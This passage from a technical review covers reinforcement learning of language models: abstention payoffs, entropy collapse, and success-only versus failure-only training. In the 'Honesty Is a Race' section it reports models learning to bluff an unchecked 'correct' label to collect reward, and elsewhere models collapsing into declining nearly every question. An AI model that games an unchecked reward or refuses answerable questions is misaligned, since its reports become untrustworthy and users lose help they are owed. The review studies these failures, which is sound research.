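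Limiting the size of each update helped much more. With that change alone, every REINFORCE run kept a high reward for 1,000 rounds of training. Replacing the network's output function with a smoother one also worked at some learning rates. The original function passes no gradient when its input is negative, so some runs may have stalled for that reason and not for lack of reward.

Kumar and colleagues also tested an actor-critic learner, which updates its policy using a second network's estimates of future reward. Even with both remedies, performance climbed well and then collapsed in five of its nine runs. In an earlier run without the remedies, they examined the second network near the point of collapse. Bids just above the threshold were actually worth about 15 points and losing bids about 10, since the learner could still win later auctions. The network valued them at about −5 and 0 respectively,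 which pushed the learner towards losing bids. The experiments used very small networks in one simple game, so they show how such a collapse can happen more than how often to expect it elsewhere.

### When a model may decline to answer

Language models often have a safe option: they can reply "I don't know". Let a correct answer earn R points, a wrong one lose λ, and an abstention earn 0. A model that is right with probability q expects qR − (1 − q)λ from answering. This is above zero when

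q > λ/(R + λ).

Without a penalty the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess raises the expected reward. With R = 1, penalties of 1, 3 and 4 set the threshold at 50%, 75% and 80%, the values that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses in its prompts. A designer who wants a threshold t sets the penalty to t/(1 − t). *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer therefore fixes the threshold at 50%, however difficult the questions are.

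Only the differences between the three payoffs matter for this decision, so a 75% threshold does not require a penalty. A paraphrase in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* scores "I don't know" at 0.75 and an error at 0. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which scores a correct answer at 1 − τ and a wrong one at −τ, where τ is the threshold.

| Form of the 75% rule | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
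|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Payment for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Threshold form | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Adding 3 to the first row and dividing by 4 gives the second. The best policy is the same in every row, but a learner without a baseline would train very differently on them. With the first row's rewards, it would sharply lower the probability of errors and learn nothing from abstentions. The second row's rewards would reinforce every abstention, while errors would produce no update. GRPO's subtraction and division make the three rows identical.

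The rule also assumes that the model can predict which questions it will get right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the payoffs provide an incentive but not this ability. A model that cannot distinguish easy from hard questions at all must treat them all the same way. If it is right 70% of the time and the penalty is 3, answering every question earns an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 per question, so it would score higher by always abstaining.

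KL penalties offer limited protection against this outcome. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) finds that a KL penalty permits collapse more readily than a penalty on how far the network's weights have moved. A simple case shows why. If a model answers with probability a, the reward gradient with respect to its log-odds of answering is proportional to a(1 − a). The gradient of the KL penalty contains the same factor, so both shrink as the model stops answering. With a KL weight of 0.001 and an average loss of 0.1 points per answer, the two gradients balance only after the odds of answering have shrunk by a factor of e^100.

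### A race between two behaviours

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on tasks where one reply always earns a reward and the other earns one only if it passes a check. In one task, a model must label a Python function "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a program confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b with no check, because tests cannot prove that a function has no bugs. The model can therefore bluff by labelling a buggy function "correct" and still earn b.

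If the model's counterexamples pass the check with probability p, an honest attempt gets an average reward of pr, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. The same condition applies to abstention. Adding λ to the payoffs for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer changes them from 1, 0 and −λ to 1 + λ, λ and 0. Then r = 1 + λ and b = λ, and the condition is again p > λ/(1 + λ).

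To study abstention, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. At the start, 70% of its answers were correct, so the critical penalty was 2.34.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed | Problems answered after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 97–99% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 1% or fewer |

The model mostly answered everything or nothing. At the three lower penalties, it rarely abstained and answered most of the problems where its success rate was too low to justify an answer. At the highest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those would have earned close to a full point each, clearly more than abstaining. The model seems to have learned one general habit, although the better choice under these payoffs depended on the question.

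The simple prediction failed at a penalty of 2.9. The model started below the accuracy it needed, but training raised its accuracy past 75% within 40 steps, before it could learn to stop answering. Below the threshold, each update makes attempts rarer but also makes the remaining attempts more accurate, so the outcome depends on which change happens faster. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77–80%, far short of the 90% it needed, and answers disappeared from the training samples by step 80.

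To test whether improvement decides the outcome, Bottman and Oblomkov built a control called the lottery. It rewards honest attempts at random, using the model's initial probability of success, so it offers the same expected reward but no reward for improving. The main task was a logic puzzle about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. At pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with a real checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to 68–85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

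No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed in any of seven combinations of task and model, and the threshold used no fitted constant. The threshold was less exact from below, since some runs just under 1 survived. Bottman and Oblomkov also built a model of the race and recorded its forecast for a harder version of the puzzle at pr/b = 0.92. It gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of winning within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs won, and all three lottery runs collapsed. With odds that low, three losses are little evidence that the percentages were right. The model also predicted that the checked runs would stay above the lottery runs. This was a better test, and the prediction held from step 60 onwards, with final scores of 20–47% for the checked runs and almost zero for the lottery runs.

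Even above the threshold, a model could get worse at detecting bugs early in training, because training on correct functions teaches it to say "correct" and this carries over to buggy ones. At pr/b = 1.25, one code model's detection of buggy functions fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps and recovered only to 39% by step 100. A larger reward for honest attempts caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training.

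The order of training mattered too. On the harder puzzle, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with rewards only for answers that passed the check, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the payoffs under which the untrained model had ended at 20–47% honest. This time the model ended at 78–82% honest in all three runs. They suggest keeping the reward high until the model's success rate is above the threshold for the intended payoffs, and only then reducing it.

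After collapse, the models' internal activity still distinguished true statements from false ones. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activity on the easier puzzle. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a true statement above a false one 92–99% of the time, although the models now called nearly every statement true.

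Most of these thresholds rest on one or two runs per setting, and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters. The experiments also used GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that restoring that division would lower the threshold on one of their models to r = b.

### The hot stove effect

The model that stopped answering also stopped receiving feedback on whether its answers had improved. Organisational researchers call this problem the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, retold by Fujikawa in *on the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*, that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

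Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any process that repeats what succeeded is biased against options that look worse at first than they are. A learner who overrates an option keeps trying it and discovers the error, but a learner who underrates it avoids it and so doesn't correct the error. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, so a learner can appear cautious or resistant to change without preferring what is safe or familiar.

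Suppose a learner in the two-action problem tries A and B once each, then always chooses the action with the higher average reward. With probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0, so the learner never tries A again. This risk is about twice that of reward-inaction at α = 0.1, and it arises because the learner gives too much weight to a single failure.

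The bias can arise even if learners don't avoid an option completely but only sample it less after poor results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive or once more if it was negative. After the extra samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while one of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of learners underestimate the option. The bias fades if sampling continues long enough.

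Penalties free the automaton from lock-in only if its dominant action sometimes fails. "I don't know" is never penalized, so a model that always gives this answer is in an absorbing state, even under a reward-penalty scheme. Penalties for wrong answers helped push it into that state.

Denrell and March found that learners choose risky and new options more often when they adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. Each of these gives another chance to an option that started badly. They also make the learner slower to give up options that really are bad.

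## Experiments that train language models on successes or failures alone

The simplest way to train a language model on successes alone is rejection fine-tuning. The model samples several answers to each problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Failures don't update the model, as in a reward-inaction scheme.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared learning from correct answers alone, which they call positive sample reinforcement, with learning from wrong answers alone, which they call negative sample reinforcement. In the success-only runs, they gave each correct answer a weight of +1 and dropped the wrong ones. In the failure-only runs, they gave each wrong answer a weight of −1 and dropped the correct ones, so the model never received a reward.

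They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style questions. In each round, the model generated eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO runs, which learn from both correct and incorrect answers. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

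| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Failure-only training raised pass@1 about as much as the methods that use every answer, without reducing the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Success-only training also raised pass@1, but the trained model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the untrained model on all three tests. On MATH, the share of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%.

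Zhu and colleagues write that a model trained only on successes does worse than the untrained model when k, the number of attempts per problem, is above 8. In their detailed results, the crossing point depends on the test. The trained model falls behind by the fourth attempt on MATH (81.6% against the untrained model's 83.7%), by the eighth on AMC23 and by the 16th on AIME 2025, where the two models then stay within about a percentage point of each other up to 128 attempts. Most of the evidence comes from MATH, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40. At 256 attempts, the trained model's deficit is one problem on AIME 2025 and three on AMC23.

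### Why successes alone might narrow a model

The one-sided runs had less data than PPO and GRPO, and the amount differed between them. When three quarters of the answers are correct, a round of 8,192 answers leaves about 6,100 for success-only training and about 2,000 for failure-only training. A shortage of samples therefore can't explain why success-only training did worse than failure-only training at high k. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is less clear, because they had more data and also a small KL penalty that the one-sided runs lacked.

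Training on successes and training on failures move a model in the same direction when averaged over its own answers, so the difference between their results must come from noise, step size or the optimiser. One likely source is problems that the model has already mastered. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, neither failure-only training nor GRPO learns from them, but success-only training still reinforces all eight. These updates cancel on average, but each round favours whichever solution methods happened to come up, much as reward-inaction drifts towards one of two equally good actions. The drift can spread to problems that the model has not mastered, because the same network weights are used for all of them.

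Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their training curves fit it. Under success-only training, the share of problems with eight correct answers rose fastest and entropy fell fastest. Under failure-only training, entropy stayed close to the untrained model's.

Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to test whether training could recover an ability the model was known to have. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before it answers, and in that mode it scores 94.5% on MATH with one attempt and 97.8% with 64. They trained and tested it with the mode switched off. Failure-only training brought it to 94.0% and 98.0%, and GRPO to 93.9% and 98.2%. Success-only training did not improve the model, and it made pass@k clearly worse on MATH and AMC23. They conclude that success-only training had strengthened the model's dominant way of answering at the expense of a better one.

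### Keeping a small reward for success

Zhu and colleagues recommend Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a correct answer a weight of +0.1 and a wrong one −1. Apart from scale, this is the same as using rewards of 1 and 0 and subtracting a fixed baseline of about 0.91. At accuracies between 63% and 77%, correct answers supply roughly 15–25% of the total absolute weight, close to the 10–20% that worked best when Le Roux and colleagues trained on stored answers.

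In the table, Weighted-REINFORCE scores less than a point higher than failure-only training on MATH with one attempt. The small reward matters more in longer runs. Zhu and colleagues report that failure-only training noticeably loses accuracy when it continues for hundreds of updates, while Weighted-REINFORCE does not, so their good results for failure-only training depend on stopping before accuracy falls.

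In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran Weighted-REINFORCE with the same model and training problems. At 256 attempts, Weighted-REINFORCE again beat GRPO on MATH, by 96.3% to 95.2%, and on AMC23, by 100% to 95%. On AIME 2025, GRPO beat Weighted-REINFORCE by 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

Nan and colleagues also found that training with fixed weights could become unstable. In one run, the number of fully solved problems suddenly dropped and wrong answers surged. They attribute this to groups in which every answer is wrong. Such groups have no effect under GRPO, but fixed weights lower the probability of every answer in them at full strength, with no correct answer to reinforce. Runs became less stable as the penalty grew relative to the reward.

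Their own method, NGRPO, softens the penalty by adding an imaginary correct answer to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. If all eight real answers are wrong, each has an advantage of about −0.35, compared with 0 under GRPO and −1 under Weighted-REINFORCE. NGRPO also clips updates from failures more tightly than updates from successes. It solved 60% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, the most of any method they tested.

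### What failure-only training costs

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the one-sided experiment on three models for 300 training steps. It used DAPO for comparison, a version of GRPO that skips groups of answers that all get the same score and lets probabilities rise further within an update.

As in the original experiments, success-only training reduced entropy quickly and failure-only training preserved it. Success-only training also shortened the answers, while failure-only training lengthened them. The accuracy gains replicated on only one of the three models.

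| Model | Successes only | Failures only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | Learns to guess answers without reasoning | Makes no steady progress and produces garbled text | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained on reasoning | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

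Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failure-only training only equalled DAPO at 32 attempts. Tang and colleagues conclude that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for certain models.

Qwen3-8B-Base's guessing shows how success-only training can entrench a poor habit. A bare answer earns the full reward whenever it is right, and wrong guesses are not penalised. The model's answers grew shorter until it gave only a final result. Its training reward fell sharply before recovering, so higher reward alone does not explain the habit.

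The experimental set-up may partly explain the garbled text. Zhu and colleagues divided each round's answers into four updates, whereas Tang and colleagues divided theirs into 16. Tang and colleagues' later updates therefore penalised answers from a more outdated version of the model, which makes collapse more likely. They also found a related problem in their software, which uses one program to generate answers and another to compute updates. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training on failures widened this gap, and larger weights on failures widened it further.

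A small reward for success again seems to prevent the worst of this. In their comparison across five benchmarks, Weighted-REINFORCE averaged about one point more than DAPO on each of the three models, including the two that failure-only training had harmed. However, they reported each method at the checkpoint that scored best on those same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score and would hide a late decline.

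### When passing the check does not mean being right

Some checkers give designers another reason to prefer training on failures. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a handful of tests may still contain a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this happens with the sample tests that accompany programming problems. Of the Qwen3-4B answers that passed, 21% were wrong on the CodeContests problem set, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO. Rewarding every pass would therefore reinforce many faulty programs.

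Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, trains the model only on answers that fail. They point out that a penalty frees probability without indicating where it should go, so they added two safeguards. The penalty on an answer fades once the model is clearly less likely to give it than the original model was. The method also multiplies each penalty by the share of the group's 16 answers that passed. If none passed, the method doesn't update the model, because nothing suggests that the model can readily produce a better answer.

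They tested Qwen3-4B against complete checkers that the training had not used.

| Training | CodeContests, pass@1 | CodeContests, pass@512 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4% | 63.6% | 26.2% | 48.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

The pattern extends from mathematics to code, but the drawback is much larger. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, failure-only training matched GRPO at one attempt. Here, the two methods that favour failures hardly improved on the untrained model at one attempt, and on CodeContests they scored ten or more points below GRPO, even though GRPO had rewarded some faulty programs.

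The gain at 512 attempts is also hard to use, because someone has to recognise the correct program among 512 candidates, and Xu and colleagues designed NOPO for tasks that have no complete checker. The gain is better evidence that the model kept its range of solutions than that it became more useful.

### Dependence on what the model already knows

Failure-only training depends unusually heavily on the pretrained model, because a softmax penalty moves probability mostly to answers that were already likely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on both mathematics and logic puzzles. They used pass@k before training to judge how familiar each kind of task was to each model.

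Failure-only training helped mainly on familiar tasks, such as mathematics for Qwen. It failed on unfamiliar ones, although ordinary training with accurate rewards still worked. For instance, Qwen solved 1.5% of SynLogic puzzles before training and 42.6% after ordinary training. When a model gets nearly everything wrong, penalizing one wrong answer mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers. Failure-only training also stabilized entropy where it did not improve accuracy, so a model that keeps its entropy is not necessarily learning.

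Another limitation is that Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models and tested them only on mathematics. When given the first 60% of a problem from MATH500, a subset of the MATH test set, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues infer from this that Qwen had probably seen such problems in pretraining. They doubt that memorisation explains why unusual training signals work, because models also benefited from random rewards on puzzles that they solved well and showed no sign of having memorised. Either way, success with these models on these tests is weak evidence about a task that is new to the model.

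### Varying the weight on failures

Removing one side of the signal altogether is a drastic intervention. Decugis and colleagues, a team at Meta, varied the weight on failures gradually. Their method, AsymGRPO, starts from the reward minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and divides every negative advantage by a constant δ. In a group with half its answers correct, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.5. A wrong one has −0.5 at δ = 1, −1 at δ = 0.5 and −0.25 at δ = 2. As δ grows without limit, the penalties vanish and only the successes remain, which amounts to rejection fine-tuning on the model's own latest answers. (Successes on mastered problems also fade in this version, because the group mean approaches 1. Zhu and colleagues' success-only training kept them at full weight.)

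This design separates the sign of the feedback from the difficulty of the problem better than moving the baseline does, because the total weight on successes is δ times the total weight on failures for every problem, easy or hard. But a smaller δ also favours easy problems, so the separation is incomplete.

Decugis and colleagues varied δ on Qwen 2.5 7B and on CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model. They trained both on competitive programming after the models had learned from worked examples. Entropy collapsed when δ was above 1 and rose when it was below 1. The table shows how changing δ affected Qwen. AIME tests whether the training carried over to mathematics.

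| Training of the 7B model | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@100 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 15.2% | 52.2% | 21.3% | 70.8% |
| Balanced (δ = 1) | 37.4% | 62.5% | 24.6% | 68.3% |
| Failures doubled (δ = 0.5) | 35.7% | 60.5% | 26.6% | 66.0% |
| Balanced, with more weight on hard problems | 40.3% | 66.0% | 26.6% | 64.9% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 28.6% | 68.3% |

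Pass@100 was slightly lower on both tests when failures had double weight than when the weights were balanced, although the work of Zhu and colleagues suggests that the extra weight should increase breadth. Across their methods, Decugis and colleagues found that higher entropy, if anything, tended to go with less diversity. Balanced training raised pass@100 on LiveCodeBench by ten points over the starting model, so learning from successes does not always reduce breadth. The differences on AIME are within the reported margins of error.

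### Few directions for success, no direction for failure

To explain why training on successes alone collapses entropy, Decugis and colleagues examined the network's internal states as it wrote its answers. After they removed the strongest direction common to all the states, those from correct answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as similar to one another as those from wrong answers. They infer that training on correct answers alone keeps updating the model in the same few directions, so it memorises a narrow set of solutions, and that the more varied updates from wrong answers interrupt this narrowing. The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, and the similarities are small (about 0.01–0.03 for correct answers and below 0.01 for wrong ones, where 1 means identical).

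They attribute the damage from putting too much weight on failures to the Adam optimiser. In their account, penalties push unused tokens up only slightly, but Adam turns that push into a full-sized step. All the unused tokens become more likely together, and the model gradually loses what it had learned from the worked examples.

The weights of the trained 7-billion-parameter models show signs of such a process. In runs that put extra weight on failures, 88% to 97% of the total change was in the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token, compared with under 10% in runs with balanced weighting. Along the main direction of change in that layer, more than 99.9% of tokens moved the same way, including tokens for Thai, Arabic and Russian text that have no use in a programming answer. This may also be why Qwen3-8B-Base wrote garbled text in Tang and colleagues'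 failure-only run, although nobody has checked that model's weights for this pattern.

The proof behind this account covers a simplified optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient and has no memory. Decugis and colleagues also simulated Adam with a realistic memory and found the same effect on rarely sampled tokens. The theory predicts whether entropy will rise or fall, but not by how much. Training the same model with and without Adam would test the account more directly.

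### Why the best balance depends on the model

Decugis and colleagues used δ = 0.3 and 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model but a single value, 0.8, for the 32-billion-parameter one. They argue that reinforcing a small model's correct answers is riskier because those answers rest on a few brittle patterns. They consider balanced weights safest when correct and wrong answers are about equally varied. Tang and colleagues also varied the weight of failures from one fifth to five times that of successes, and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best in validation when failures had twice the weight.

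The evidence that model size is the cause is weak. The change in the final layer was much less lopsided in the larger model, but that model also had a milder δ, so either the size or the δ could be responsible. As the table shows, δ = 0.5 was no better than balanced weights for programming even in the small model.

Their preferred method, FADE, therefore uses extra penalties only when the model seems to need them. It sets

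δ = 1 + current entropy − target entropy,

and keeps the result between 0.3 and 1. Successes and failures have equal weight until entropy falls below the target. If it falls 0.5 below, δ is 0.5 and failures count double. FADE also shifts the emphasis between easy and hard problems, concentrating on those whose success rate is near the model's current average. When Decugis and colleagues removed the adjustment of δ, entropy collapsed, and when they removed the adjustment for difficulty, the model lost diversity.

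One FADE run complicates their account of the damage, because it suggests that a model can still learn something useful when the change in its final layer is concentrated in one direction. With a high entropy target, the change became as concentrated as in the runs with a fixed extra weight on failures, yet that setting had the highest pass@1 on AIME 2025 of all the methods tested on the small model, at 31.3%.

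Most of FADE's advantage over balanced training appears to come from its choice of problems. On LiveCodeBench, adding a fixed preference for hard problems while still balancing successes and failures produced 3.5 of FADE's 5.7 extra points at pass@100 and 2.9 of its 3.3 at pass@1.

The team trained its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, to fix faults in real software, and varied only the weighting by difficulty. Before training, ten times as many attempts cut the share of unsolved tasks by a factor of roughly 2.5. After balanced training the factor was about 2.2, and with more weight on hard problems it stayed at about 2.5. Balanced training had raised the model's success rate faster on tasks it already solved fairly often than on tasks it rarely solved. Training can therefore make extra attempts less useful even when successes and failures carry equal weight.

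## Measurements of entropy collapse

A language model's average token entropy is easier to interpret as a number of options. This section uses natural logarithms, so e raised to the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would be just as unpredictable. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured an entropy of 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, which is like choosing evenly among 1.4 tokens. After GRPO training on mathematics problems, entropy was 0.018, or 1.02 tokens.

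In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell smoothly over the course of training in every model they compared, though its starting level and the speed of the fall depended on the model and the training problems.

### Four kinds of update

Hao and colleagues also worked out how a single update changes the entropy at one position. If the model samples a token with probability π where the entropy is H, and the token's advantage is A, the change is roughly proportional to

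−A·π(1 − π)(ln π + H).

The last bracket changes sign at π = e^(−H). A token counts as likely if its probability is above this threshold and unlikely otherwise. The advantage can be positive or negative, so there are four cases.

Suppose the model chooses token A with probability 70%, B with 20% and C with 10%. The entropy is 0.802, so the dividing line is at about 45% and only A counts as likely. The table shows one softmax update with a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one.

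| Sampled token and outcome | A, B and C afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A (likely), correct answer | 71.0%, 19.3%, 9.7% | 0.788 (falls) |
| C (unlikely), correct answer | 68.1%, 20.5%, 11.4% | 0.834 (rises) |
| C (unlikely), wrong answer | 71.8%, 19.5%, 8.7% | 0.770 (falls) |
| A (likely), wrong answer | 69.0%, 20.7%, 10.3% | 0.816 (rises) |

Penalising C lowers the entropy more than twice as much as rewarding A does. A gains the probability taken from C, plus a little from B. Penalties meant to keep a model's output varied can therefore make it less varied if they fall mainly on unusual tokens.

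The model samples A seven times as often as C, but each update on C has a larger effect. If all three tokens succeeded equally often, the rises and falls in entropy would cancel on average. Entropy falls when likely tokens succeed more often than unlikely ones, as one would expect with a competent pretrained model. If A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and B and C 40% of the time, the average update lowers entropy by about 0.008. Successes and failures each contribute about half of that.

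Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, expressed this condition as a covariance. Entropy falls when tokens with a higher log-probability tend to get larger increases in their scores. They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models, and it gave the correct direction of entropy change in 42. Because they used the score changes that training had produced, the result confirms the arithmetic but doesn't explain why training favoured the likely tokens.

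Hao and colleagues tested the four cases by altering a tenth of the updates in each, using tokens with probabilities above 80% or below 20%. When they deleted updates that should lower entropy, or doubled those that should raise it, entropy ended higher than under ordinary GRPO in all four cases. The reverse interventions lowered it, and altering more tokens had a larger effect. The formula predicts the size of a change less well than its direction. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured changes, but a linear correlation of only about 0.4. This may be partly because the formula ignores how an update to one token's score moves the scores of the others.

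### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy H and test performance R:

R = b − a·e^H,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. At H = 0 the curve reaches its ceiling, b − a. On this view a model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it has none left. The evidence comes from 11 models in four families, which the team trained with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains.

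*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a proof that, without entropy control, a policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient, which is a plausible mechanism for the ceiling. The two-action softmax learner has the same property, since its updates shrink with x(1 − x).

However, the curve's close fit does not show that entropy has to fall for accuracy to rise. In these runs entropy falls almost continuously while accuracy mostly rises, so a curve with two free constants could fit them well whatever the cause. Jin and colleagues added a bonus that held entropy near its starting value, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose during training, ending at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO without the bonus. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites a result in the other direction, in which Agarwal and colleagues improved models by explicitly training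 them to have lower entropy. The curve may describe training when nobody intervenes, but the ceiling it predicts is not a limit on what the model can learn.

### Tokens with positive advantage

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. They argue that because a model samples likely tokens most often, positive advantages mostly raise the probability of tokens that are already likely, while negative advantages mostly lower it. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one sign of advantage removed, and then by changing the weight on positive advantages during training. In their entropy-guided version, the weight starts at zero. At each step it rises by 0.05 if entropy is above a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.05 if below, staying between 0 and 1.

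The table gives results on five mathematics tests. Accuracy is the average over 64 answers per problem.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
| Entropy-guided re-weighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
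| GRPO with a lower lower clipping limit | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

The one-sided runs differ greatly in entropy, which agrees with other teams' success-only and failure-only experiments. But the explanation is incomplete. In the three-token example, the two signs lower entropy equally, because the larger size of updates on unlikely tokens offsets their rarity. Something else must cause the difference between the runs, such as the optimiser, clipping, or repeated updates on the same answers. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that repeated updates matter a great deal. With one update per batch of answers, GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.118, more than six times its entropy with four updates per batch.

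Re-weighting controlled entropy as intended, but it improved accuracy by less than a point over GRPO. The gain of about two points in pass@64 is also small, since one AIME problem changes that average by 0.67 points. GRPO with one update per batch and no re-weighting did slightly better on pass@64, at 74.4%. On programming and instruction-following tests, which the training had not covered, re-weighting averaged 19.4% and GRPO 21.1%.

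### Asymmetric clipping

The usual clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability a token had when the model generated the answer. Updates on a correct answer stop raising a token's probability once the token has become 20% more likely, and updates on a wrong answer stop lowering it once the token has become 20% less likely.

*DAPO* (2025) explains that the upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A token that starts at 1% probability can rise only to about 1.2% before the limit stops it, while one that starts at 90% never reaches the limit because it would have to pass 108%. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%. These are unlikely tokens in correct answers, and reinforcing them raises entropy.

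The team therefore raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one unchanged. The difference grows over successive batches, because each batch starts from the model's latest probabilities. If a token's probability rose by the maximum in every batch, it would take 22 batches to climb from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The change raised entropy, and accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 36% to 38%. This was 2 points of the overall improvement from 30% to 50%, which came from several changes made one after another.

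The lower limit protects rare tokens from penalties, so relaxing it has the opposite effect. Entropy rose throughout training when Hao and colleagues set the lower limit at 0.9, but fell rapidly towards zero at 0.8 or below. Extreme settings of either limit reduced accuracy. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests was 44.2% with the usual limits, 42.3% with an upper limit of 1.8, and 42.0% with a lower limit of 0.2.

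*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports both effects with real rewards and with random ones, which carry no information about which answers work. Some of the entropy collapse in ordinary training may therefore come from clipping rather than from learning.

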